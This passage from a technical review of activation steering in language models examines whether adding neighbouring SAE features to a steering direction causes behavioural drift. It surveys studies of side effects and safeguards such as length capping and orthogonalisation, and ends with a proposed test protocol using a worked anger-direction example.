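| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Swap | 99.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | 99.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQ-Swap | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 99.3 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Macnoise | 100.0 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 99.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

SpARE lost 14.7 points on average and KPI lost 3.0. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B on NQ-Swap, where KPI used 11 features, and was close to zero for the same model on Macnoise. KPI also corrected more wrong answers than SpARE in all six cases, so its smaller losses weren't just due to a weaker effect.

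This is good evidence that a long list of features can do harm, but weak evidence about adding neighbours, because SpARE didn't choose its features for being close to a seed. The two methods also differed in their layers, their strengths and whether they removed features. Zhang and colleagues sometimes set KPI's strength below its most effective level because the higher setting did worse on this same check, and they don't mention doing the same for SpARE.

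We also can't tell from accuracy what kind of harm occurred. A fluent answer about the wrong subject would be drift and a garbled one would be general damage, but both are scored as wrong.

The damage from steering depends on where it is applied. Gemma 2 9B scored 69.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, without steering. When Zhang and colleagues steered with SpARE's features from NQ-Swap at the last token of the prompt, the score fell only to 68.9%. When they steered at every token, it fell to 23.0%, about what guessing would give, and the model produced fragments of web addresses. KPI's features left it at 60.1%. Testing an expanded direction at only one position could likewise miss serious damage at others.

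### How many behaviours does one direction change?

Ong, Sim and colleagues measured side effects much more broadly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, from explaining with analogies to detecting harmful intent, and studied how steering toward each one affected all the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model they did the following:

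1. Compute a difference of means for every behaviour, and keep the directions that reliably change their own behaviour. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 passed.
2. Find the widest range of steering strengths that doesn't spoil the text.
3. Steer at five strengths within that range, with four responses at each, on 96 prompts. The prompts include coding problems, angry customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
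4. Have another model, Gemma 4 31B, score every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as strength increases, then average the slopes over the prompts.

Ong and colleagues call the resulting table a cross-effect matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average slope of behaviour j's score against steering strength when they steer toward behaviour i. Multiplying the slope by the width of the strength range gives the change in score. For example, a slope of 5 over a range 0.08 wide is a change of 0.4 points.

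Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward clearer explanations of policy raised the score for taking initiative by 1.09 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control test, so the side effects come from the specific directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

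The scores depend on the judge model. A second judge model from another company agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ranking matched the judge's well on only four. We can therefore be less sure that a reader would notice the same changes.

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Many directions make the model either terser or more elaborate, with more examples and initiative. If an anger direction's neighbours all make the model write at greater length, adding more of them won't average out this shared error.

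### Why similarity can't show that a neighbour is safe

Side effects often differ depending on which behaviour someone steers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Most of these pairs held up when Ong and colleagues retested them, including all 39 in Gemma 3 4B.

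Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, can't represent a pair of behaviours whose effects on each other differ, because it is the same in both directions. Suppose steering toward A raises B by 0.3, and steering toward B lowers A by 0.3. A forecast based only on their cosine must be the same for both effects. A forecast of +0.3 is right for the first effect and off by 0.6 for the second. The forecast with the smallest squared error is zero, which wrongly suggests that the two behaviours don't affect each other.

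Asymmetry only partly explains cosine's poor record. A symmetric measure must get one sign wrong in each pair of effects with opposite signs, but it could still get the sign right for 87% to 91% of these effects. When Ong and colleagues used cosine to predict the effects for held-out behaviours, it explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, so choosing it required measuring the side effects it was supposed to predict.

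Another likely reason is that cosine similarity compares two vectors at the layer where they are added, while side effects depend on what later layers do with them. The direction that produces a behaviour can also differ from the one that detects it, as it often does for SAE features.

So a low cosine with an unwanted direction is not evidence that a neighbour is safe to add. Someone expanding an anger direction might reject any neighbour close to a profanity direction, but a neighbour at right angles to profanity could still make the model swear. In three versions of a test on Gemma 3 4B, Ong and colleagues found correlations of only 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05 between a direction's cosine with refusal and its measured effect on refusal.

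Cosine was more useful for finding directions with similar side effects. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar direction already in the matrix gave the best forecasts for a new direction. These forecasts had rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52 with the new direction's actual side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for forecasts made directly from cosine. A close neighbour of the seed is therefore less likely to introduce entirely new side effects, but it may well strengthen those the seed already has.

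Ong and colleagues also built a forecast that doesn't require any steering. From ordinary text, they trained a matrix W that predicts how a change at the steering layer will look a few layers later, and a detector r for each behaviour. The forecast for direction v is r · (Wv). Among the strongest tenth of forecasts, the sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Since the formula is linear, the forecast for an expanded direction is a simple sum:

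r · W(s + wn) = r · (Ws) + w × r · (Wn)

This would let someone screen thousands of neighbours for likely effects on profanity or sadness with little compute. But Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts only on single directions, and a method that gets about a quarter of the signs wrong can't replace measuring the result.

### Losing a useful behaviour along with an unwanted one

People who steer against sycophancy want a model to stop abandoning correct answers when a user objects, but not to ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured yielding and updating separately. Yielding means giving up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one without evidence. Updating means correcting a wrong answer after receiving a note with the relevant facts.

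The direction for each behaviour, yielding and updating, is the average change in activations after the user's follow-up message. Across four models and four datasets, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, at least twice the 0.20 between the anger and profanity features that NIFS treated as neighbours. A search for neighbours of the yielding direction would probably rank the updating direction near the top, and subtracting the expanded direction would then steer the model away from both behaviours.

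Part of this similarity may come from how Ma and colleagues built the directions. For each one, they compared a conversation with a follow-up message to one without, so both directions include the effect that any follow-up message has on the activations.

Their most striking result comes from training rather than steering. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced yielding by 32.9 points, but it also reduced updating by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as their own claim.

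The steering results are much weaker. Ma and colleagues steered only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In twelve of their basic settings they targeted only yielding, and it fell in eight. Among those eight, updating fell on at least one of its two measures in three settings and rose on both in another three. The clearest loss was in Llama 3.2 3B, where yielding fell by 11.1 points and updating fell by 2.7 points on one measure and 5.3 on the other. With 120 test questions, those changes amount to about five, two and four answers. Steering against sycophancy can therefore weaken updating, but this test is too small to show how often.

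### Changing the tense and getting a new subject

Even steering a model's grammar can change what it writes about. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B toward the past, present or future tense. When the models were free to write any sentence, the best settings produced the right tense in usable text 94% and 96% of the time.

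But the subject often changed too. Without steering, Llama responded to the prompt "Generate one sentence:" with a sentence about background checks for employees. Steering toward the past produced a sentence about a sunny wedding, and steering toward the present produced a self-introduction by a 25-year-old student. All three prompts in the published examples produced a self-introduction by a 25-year-old when steered toward the present, so this change was probably not random.

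It is less clear that the direction itself contains anything about young adults. A self-introduction may just be one of the most likely sentences when a model has to write in the present tense. One could check this by asking for the present tense in the prompt instead of steering. If the same subjects appear, the change comes with writing in the present tense and isn't a fault in the direction.

Open-ended prompts made these changes easier to see. Klerings and colleagues scored how similar steered text was in meaning to unsteered text, with 1 as the maximum. The score averaged 0.56 when the model could write anything, 0.69 when it had to repeat a sentence, and 0.77 when it had to change a sentence's tense. Their measures of success and text quality didn't capture the change of subject.

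Combining two related directions, by adding the new tense and subtracting the original one, lowered success by an average of 4% for Llama and 12.5% for Qwen, and made the steering less selective. Removing only as much of the original tense as the activation contained mostly fixed the problem. This suggests that a second direction can do harm if applied too strongly, even when it is relevant.

### Drift at different strengths

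How much drift we see also depends on steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of words. They proved that, as strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. Words outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than words inside it. (Some peak below zero, so positive steering only makes them rarer.)

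Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the probability of each word by e^(αM) and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. M measures how much more likely the word is after text about the target concept than after the contrasting text. As α increases, a word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the current average, which also rises.

We can use the formula with invented numbers to see what a neighbour might do. Suppose a model is writing to the landlord and its next word will be "kindly" (90%), "sadly" (8%) or "furious" (2%). The anger seed has an M of −2 for "kindly", 0 for "sadly" and 2 for "furious". A sadness neighbour has an M of 2 for "sadly" and 0 for the others. Adding it with weight 0.5 raises the M of "sadly" from 0 to 1.

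| Strength | Seed: "sadly" | Seed: "furious" | Expanded: "sadly" | Expanded: "furious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 12% | 25% | 11% |
| 1 | 23% | 42% | 45% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 76% | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 92% | 35% | 64% |

At low strength, the seed makes "sadly" more likely even without a neighbour. So if we tested the seed only at strength 1, we might conclude that it causes a lot of sadness, when a stronger setting would cause less.

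The fairest comparison is between settings that produce the same amount of anger. The expanded direction brings "furious" to 50% at strength 1.5, with "sadly" at 45%. The seed brings "furious" to 50% at a strength of about 1.1, with "sadly" at 22%. Adding the neighbour therefore roughly doubles the sadness for the same amount of anger. A comparison at strength 0.5 would have shown a much smaller gap, 25% against 17%.

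Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts don't divide neatly into separate sets of words. For example, many words suit both an angry letter and a sad one. Their tests on eleven language models still supported their predictions.

### The trade-off between effect and damage

Real steering methods usually cause more damage as they become more effective. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It measured how clearly the model expressed a requested concept, and combined eleven measures of side effects, such as fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals.

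Some activation steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model, but all of those had worse side effects. One of the strongest, A-PSR, learns a direction in every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised concept expression in the 9B model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their ranges. The advantage of prompting didn't depend much on how Yang and colleagues weighted the eleven measures. It held under more than 99% of random weightings, and under about 90% of those that put most of the weight on only a few measures.

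The methods people would most likely use to make a seed did much worse. The next table covers 50 concepts in the 9B model and shows each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
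| One SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Difference of means with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Steering with a single SAE feature reduced relevance and fluency each by more than it increased concept expression. Adding neighbours could improve a lot on such a weak seed, but there is little tolerance for any further damage they cause.

The damage was often worse on unfamiliar prompts. When Yang and colleagues prompted the same model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference of means expressed the concept slightly more strongly than in English (a gain of 0.54), but the loss of relevance grew from 0.38 to 0.67. Testing only on prompts like those used to build the direction would have missed this.

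Some side effects were helpful. Weak steering with some methods raised the 2B model's score on MMLU, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance could produce the gains, reversing the direction should not have mattered. An added neighbour could in principle improve an unrelated ability too, but this would need testing before anyone chose a neighbour for that reason.

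### How to test expansion for drift

The results described so far don't settle whether expanded directions cause drift. SAE-RSV's gains are in success rates on five behaviours, and the NIFS results also cover fluency. We can't tell from these measures whether, for example, a model that became less toxic also became terser or refused more often. Ong and colleagues measured a wide range of behaviours but steered with one direction at a time. None of Yang and colleagues' 23 methods adds neighbours to a seed.

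A direct test would compare three directions:

- the seed alone
- the seed plus its neighbours
- the seed plus the same number of random features, with the same weights

The random features should come from the same SAE and be about as active as the neighbours. Random vectors would be too easy to beat, since they hardly changed the scores in Ong and colleagues' control test. Several random sets would be better than one, because a single set might happen to include a harmful feature.

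The researchers would then adjust the strength of each direction until all three had the same on-target effect on a separate set of prompts. For anger, that might be a rise of 0.5 points on a four-point scale. If a direction couldn't reach the target without spoiling the text, that would also be a finding.

Next, they would score the responses on a wide panel of behaviours, such as the 67 from Ong and colleagues. Before anyone sees the results, the panel should also be given concepts that seem likely to appear based on the neighbours' descriptions, such as profanity and sadness. A rise in sadness would be drift, while a loss of fluency or mathematical ability would be more general damage. Some prompts should be open-ended, and some should differ from those used to build the seed.

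An average could hide serious failures, so the test should also report the share of prompts where adding neighbours gives worse results, as search researchers do with queries. Responses vary from run to run, so some prompts will look worse by chance. Comparing two runs that use the seed alone would show how many to expect.

The test would take a manageable number of responses. Ong and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 96 prompts, or 1,920 per direction. At that rate, testing one seed, its expanded version and ten random versions would take about 23,000 responses, less than a fifth of what they generated for each model. The test would need to cover many seeds, both good and poor, because query expansion helped weak search engines more than strong ones.

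If the neighbours and the random features both increased side effects, the problem would be adding extra features, whatever their meaning. If only the neighbours made the model sadder or more profane, their meaning would be the likely cause. The expanded direction might also have fewer side effects than the seed at the same level of anger, which could happen if the neighbours' separate errors cancelled out. Expansion would then reduce drift.

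## Which safeguards carry over to steering, and where does the comparison fail?

Most safeguards from search have a steering version, but researchers have tried few of them on an expanded direction (a seed with neighbours added). In the table, "tested" means someone has measured the safeguard on an expanded direction, and "partly tested" means the evidence is incomplete or comes from another kind of steering.

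| Safeguard in search | Steering version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give the original query a large weight | Give the seed much more weight than its neighbours | Partly tested |
| Test each added term | Steer with each neighbour and measure what changes | Partly tested |
| Use negative examples | Subtract features known to be noise | Tested |
| Expand only some queries | Expand only weak seeds | Untested |
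| Penalise near-duplicates | Reject neighbours that repeat the seed or each other | Untested |
| None needed | Cap the length of the expanded direction | Partly tested |

The last row has no search equivalent because lengthening a whole query vector doesn't change the ranking.

### Weighting the seed and capping the length

NIFS reduces each neighbour's strength according to its cosine with a core feature, which seemed to help. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a similar benefit from unequal weights when they steered at two layers at once. They chose the first layer in advance because it responded well to steering on neutral prompts, and gave it 80% of the weight. They chose the second for each prompt, as the layer that responded most to it. On Llama 3 8B, the mixture separated the high and low versions of a trait by an average of 2.64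 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.47 for the first layer alone and 0.98 for the second. Steering got much weaker when the second layer's share rose above 30%, but that limit may not apply to expansion, because the weights were split between layers rather than neighbours.

Neighbours with small individual weights can still add up to a large vector. Suppose the seed has length 1 and four neighbours, also of length 1, each get a weight of 0.25. If the neighbours are at right angles to each other, their weighted sum has length 0.5. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, the weighted sum has length 0.92, almost as long as the seed. Limiting the length of this sum is therefore safer than limiting each weight.

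The whole expanded direction needs a limit too, or it may win just by being stronger. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a simple cap when it combines several directions into one. It rescales the result to the length of the original difference of means. For an expanded direction, the same rule would be

v_capped = (length of s / length of v_expanded) × v_expanded

The earlier example turned the seed (1, 0) into (1.4, 0.3), which has length 1.43. Capping the length at 1 gives (0.98, 0.21), so adding the new component slightly reduces the push along the seed, from 1 to 0.98, whereas without the cap that push rises to 1.4.

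Directions of equal length can have unequal effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two methods more carefully by making both turn the activation through the same angle, so that they differ only in how they change the activation's length. A cap is a good default for building the direction, but a fair final test still has to match the directions' effects on behaviour.

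Capping also means that each added direction weakens the push along the others. If four directions of length 1 are at right angles and have equal weights, a sum capped at length 1 pushes only 0.5 along each. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined up to four writing-style vectors in four ways, including averaging them and applying them at different layers. With every method, the styles became much less noticeable as the number of vectors grew. They wanted all the styles to show, whereas expansion only needs the seed's behaviour to show. Still, a long list of neighbours could dilute the seed in the same way.

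### Testing neighbours and finding duplicates

Existing tests of whether a feature can steer at all, such as the output score from Arad and colleagues, take little compute. A threshold of 0.01 on that score removed about 60% of the features in their sample. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, selecting features by the change in the model's confidence worked better than selecting them by output score.

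Those tests use one feature at a time. For expansion, we need to know what the neighbour contributes when the seed is already there:

contribution of n = effect(s + wn, capped) − effect(s)

The same subtraction works for each side effect. A frustration feature could have little effect alone but make the anger seed work on formal letters when the two are combined. A profanity feature could easily pass the output-score test because it makes swear words likely, even though swearing is an unwanted side effect. Nobody seems to have reported the subtraction test for neighbours.

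A neighbour that nearly duplicates the seed takes up a place on the list but does little harm once the length is capped. For example, if its cosine with the seed is 0.95 and its weight is 0.5, the capped direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the seed.

Duplicates among the neighbours matter more. Two almost identical profanity features give profanity twice the intended weight. A similarity penalty therefore makes more sense between neighbours than between a neighbour and the seed. Penalising all similarity would be hard to justify, because Liu and colleagues found that features similar to the core worked better than random ones from the same pool.

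### Removing unwanted components

In SAE-RSV, subtracting features judged irrelevant helped about half as much as adding relevant ones. A more general way to remove a component is to make the steering direction perpendicular to it:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Here u is the unwanted direction, with length 1, and v · u measures how much of u is in v. If v also has length 1 and its cosine with u is c, removing the u component leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²). A cosine of 0.2 leaves 98% of the length, and a cosine of 0.68 leaves 73%.

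Bhandari and colleagues tried removing the overlap between steering directions for five personality traits. The cosine between extraversion and openness was 0.68, and neuroticism had negative cosines with all the others. Making all five directions perpendicular reduced their overlap but also made steering substantially weaker. The researchers suggest that the traits share components the model needs to respond sensibly, so they removed the overlap only between pairs with cosines above 0.5.

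They don't publish figures for the loss, and the 0.5 threshold may not suit other directions. Separating agreeableness from openness also hurt results significantly, although their cosine was only 0.37 and the remaining vector would have been 93% as long as the original. The remaining length is therefore a poor guide to the remaining steering ability. Removing profanity from an anger direction might barely weaken its effect on anger, but someone would have to measure the anger afterwards to find out.

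Another approach is to learn each new direction with the earlier ones already in place. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, steer several traits at successive layers. If they learn each direction from ordinary activations, the later directions don't fit, because the earlier steering has changed the activations they are added to. Their method works as follows:

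1. Train a classifier to separate high and low examples of one trait, and use its weights as the first direction.
2. Steer with that direction at random strengths and record the activations at a later layer.
3. Train the next direction on a mixture of these activations and unsteered ones.
4. Repeat for each further trait.

On Llama 3 8B, the sequentially trained directions produced higher personality scores than naive combinations for the same loss of text quality. Hoppe and colleagues left the naive combinations out of their main comparison on a three-trait personality because the text became incoherent before the three traits had shifted very far. The answers were at most 20 tokens long, too short to show whether the personality lasts through a text as long as a letter.

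In the anger example, this would mean learning the frustration direction from examples already steered with the anger seed. The new direction might then capture what frustration adds to anger, but nobody has tried this on an expanded seed.

Simple addition can work when directions overlap. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors and found that both traits increased. When they subtracted "compassionate" instead, the model stayed outgoing but became less agreeable. They add all their vectors at one layer, so no vector is added to activations that a vector at an earlier layer has changed. This may be why they had less trouble than Hoppe and colleagues. SAE-RSV and NIFS also use one layer, so sequential training may matter less for them.

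The result of adding vectors still depends on how they overlap. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one model, the cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert answers, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic answers. If all four vectors have length 1, adding the first pair to an activation moves it by 0.55 along each vector in the pair, while adding the second pair moves it by 1.46.

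ORBIT avoids this by turning the activation toward a combined target without changing its length. It also discards directions that are almost completely redundant and skips tokens that already point the right way. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B toward three personality traits at once, the average trait score rose from 1.92 to 3.75 out of 10 with ORBIT, but only to 2.33 with simple addition. Coherence was also higher with ORBIT, at 90.1 out of 100 compared with 86.3. However, ORBIT steers at every layer and simple addition usually steers at only a few, so we can't tell from these results how much turning the activation, instead of adding to it, helped.

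### Measuring collateral damage

All these methods need some measure of what else the activation gained or lost. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define one. Let Δ be the change that steering makes to an activation, and let f be the direction of some feature that steering was not meant to change. The product f · Δ is how far the activation moves along f. Squaring it and averaging over all such features gives the collateral damage:

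damage = average of (f · Δ)² = ΔᵀΣΔ

The matrix Σ is the average of ffᵀ. It measures how much damage a move in each direction does, including directions that many features share. With ordinary steering, Δ is αv, so doubling the strength α quadruples the damage.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Σ has to be estimated. An SAE could supply the features, each weighted by its average squared activity, but this ignores that some features tend to be active together. Nguyen and colleagues instead average hhᵀ over ordinary text, where h is an activation. This accounts for features that are active together and doesn't require an SAE.

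In the anger example, weighting by ordinary text can have the awkward effect of assigning less damage to a direction that contains more profanity, because profanity is rare. Suppose a constantly used formality feature has weight 9, a rare profanity feature has weight 1, and the two are at right angles. A candidate direction that moves the activation by 0.1 along formality and 0.3 along profanity has a damage of 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.18. Another that moves it by 0.3 along formality and 0.1 along profanity has a damage of 0.82.

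Nguyen and colleagues let users set their own weights. Raising profanity's weight to 25 changes the two results to 2.34 and 1.06, which reverses the choice, so the person steering has to decide which side effects matter. Even then, the formula measures movement only at the layer where steering happens, so it could be used to screen neighbours but not to approve them.

### Predicting which seeds will steer reliably

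Selective expansion in search tries to identify the queries that expansion will hurt. The closest work in steering predicts which directions will work well, often before anyone steers with them.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied difference-of-means directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the difference vectors from individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the average difference vector.

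Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, extended this by computing 500 difference vectors per concept, from five pairs of prompts and 100 questions. They found that the layers where the vectors agreed most, measured just before the model began its answer, were usually good places to steer. Searching only the 15 best layers took 39.8% fewer trials on average to get close to the best result.

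They also measured what they call granularity, which is high when the prompts agree on a direction for each question but the direction changes from question to question. Concepts with high granularity took longer to tune and ended with lower scores. The correlation between granularity and the best score was −0.46, so granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that score.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor. It applies the model's final word-prediction step to activations from an earlier layer and measures how often the output is already the right next word. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward a particular continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77, while steering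 on whether a number was odd or even typically changed it by less than 0.01.

Billa's measure also helped predict how large an effect steering could have for a given amount of disturbance to 50 unrelated prompts. But it requires a single correct next word, which an angry letter doesn't have. When Billa compared five less uniform sets of tasks, its correlation with steerability was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

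In one test on Gemma 2 2B, Khan and colleagues' crowding measure predicted the strength required for SAE features better (rank correlation −0.44) than a trial at low strength did (−0.34).

These measures predict how well a direction steers, but nobody has shown that they predict how much it would gain from added neighbours. They can still suggest when to try another fix before expansion. A seed at the wrong layer should be moved. If its difference vectors disagree because there are too few examples, more examples should help. If angry letters and angry replies to insults need different directions, adding neighbours still produces one direction that compromises between them, and a separate direction for each kind of prompt may work better. Expansion makes most sense when the layer and strength are well chosen but the seed still misses some recognisable part of the behaviour.

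### Where steering differs from search

Steering often starts with labelled examples, whereas a search engine usually has only a few query words and some unchecked results. If we also use those labels to choose which neighbours to keep, expansion resembles judged feedback, which has worked much better than pseudo-relevance feedback. But choosing neighbours by cosine alone doesn't use the labels. The labelled examples may also be a different kind of text from the text we want to steer. Subbiah and colleagues made their vectors from short questions and found that many worked much worse on emails and summaries. Examples of angry chat replies may therefore be little help in choosing neighbours that improve a letter.

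A search engine has to expand each new query in a fraction of a second, whereas the maker of a steering direction can spend hours testing it, because the same direction can serve thousands of prompts. Many of the weaker safeguards from search exist to avoid running slow tests on every query, so they are less attractive for steering. A mistake in the direction also does more harm, because it affects every prompt.

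Search failures are also easier to notice. Someone who searches for an animal and gets a page of cars can see that the results are wrong and retype the query, but someone who reads a steered answer doesn't see the unsteered one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering toward compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. A reader who sees only one of these long, kind answers might well think it normal. Researchers therefore need to measure side effects against both the seed direction and the unsteered model, on prompts where nobody expects trouble.

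In vector search, an engineer can calculate exactly how much an added term changes a document's score. A steering vector's effect depends on the later layers, so the engineer has to measure that effect. In Billa's tests on Gemma 2 2B, steering prompts about London toward "Paris" worked at a late layer but had no effect at the middle layer.

Finally, too much strength can ruin the text. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of their test results because the output had degenerated, for example into repeated words. Hoppe and colleagues set limits in advance, rejecting any strength that raises perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model) by 50% or more, or lowers coherence by 25% or more. An expanded direction needs its own limit, because adding neighbours can change the strength at which the text breaks down.

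### Which neighbours should the anger direction keep?

Suppose an anger seed works on replies to insults but rarely on formal letters, even after its maker has added more varied examples and searched for a better layer. The table gives invented results for adding each of five candidate neighbours at weight 0.2 and capping the length. The last three columns show how anger, swearing and sadness change from the seed alone, on four-point scales. Anger is measured on letters, and the other two on a wide range of prompts.

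| Neighbour | Cosine with seed | Anger | Swearing | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritation | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Frustration | 0.35 | +0.25 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Injustice | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Profanity | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sadness | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.35 |

Of the neighbouring features, frustration and injustice are worth keeping. Irritation repeats the seed, profanity adds four times as much swearing as anger, and sadness makes the letters less angry. Choosing the two neighbours with the highest cosine similarities would have kept irritation and left out injustice.

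No steering experiment has established the best weight, so a cautious start is to give the neighbours' sum a length of about 0.3, compared with 1 for the seed. That is a share of about 23%. It falls between the 15% that worked in Sun's search experiments and the 43% that Rocchio's rule gives to feedback with its usual settings. If the cosine between frustration and injustice is 0.5, each needs a weight of about 0.17. The expanded direction then has length 1.14, and capping it to length 1 gives

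v = 0.88 × anger + 0.15 × frustration + 0.15 × injustice

This direction still has a cosine of 0.97 with the seed. Halving and doubling the neighbours' weights are also worth trying on the tuning prompts.

The final test uses new prompts and compares the expanded direction with the seed, with strengths set so that both make letters equally angry. Whoever built the expansion should reject it if the seed at higher strength produces the same anger with no more side effects, or if adding random features works as well as adding the chosen ones. They should also reject it if swearing or sadness rises more than 0.1 points above the seed's level, or if more prompts get worse than better.

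Suppose both directions raise anger in letters by 0.5 points. The seed also raises swearing by 0.15 and sadness by 0.10, while the expanded direction raises swearing by 0.08 and sadness by 0.30. The expansion fails because it adds 0.20 points more sadness than the seed, even though it adds less swearing and neither neighbour added more than 0.04 points of sadness in the separate tests. The researcher could try again with frustration alone or with lower weights, but would need another set of new prompts for the final test.
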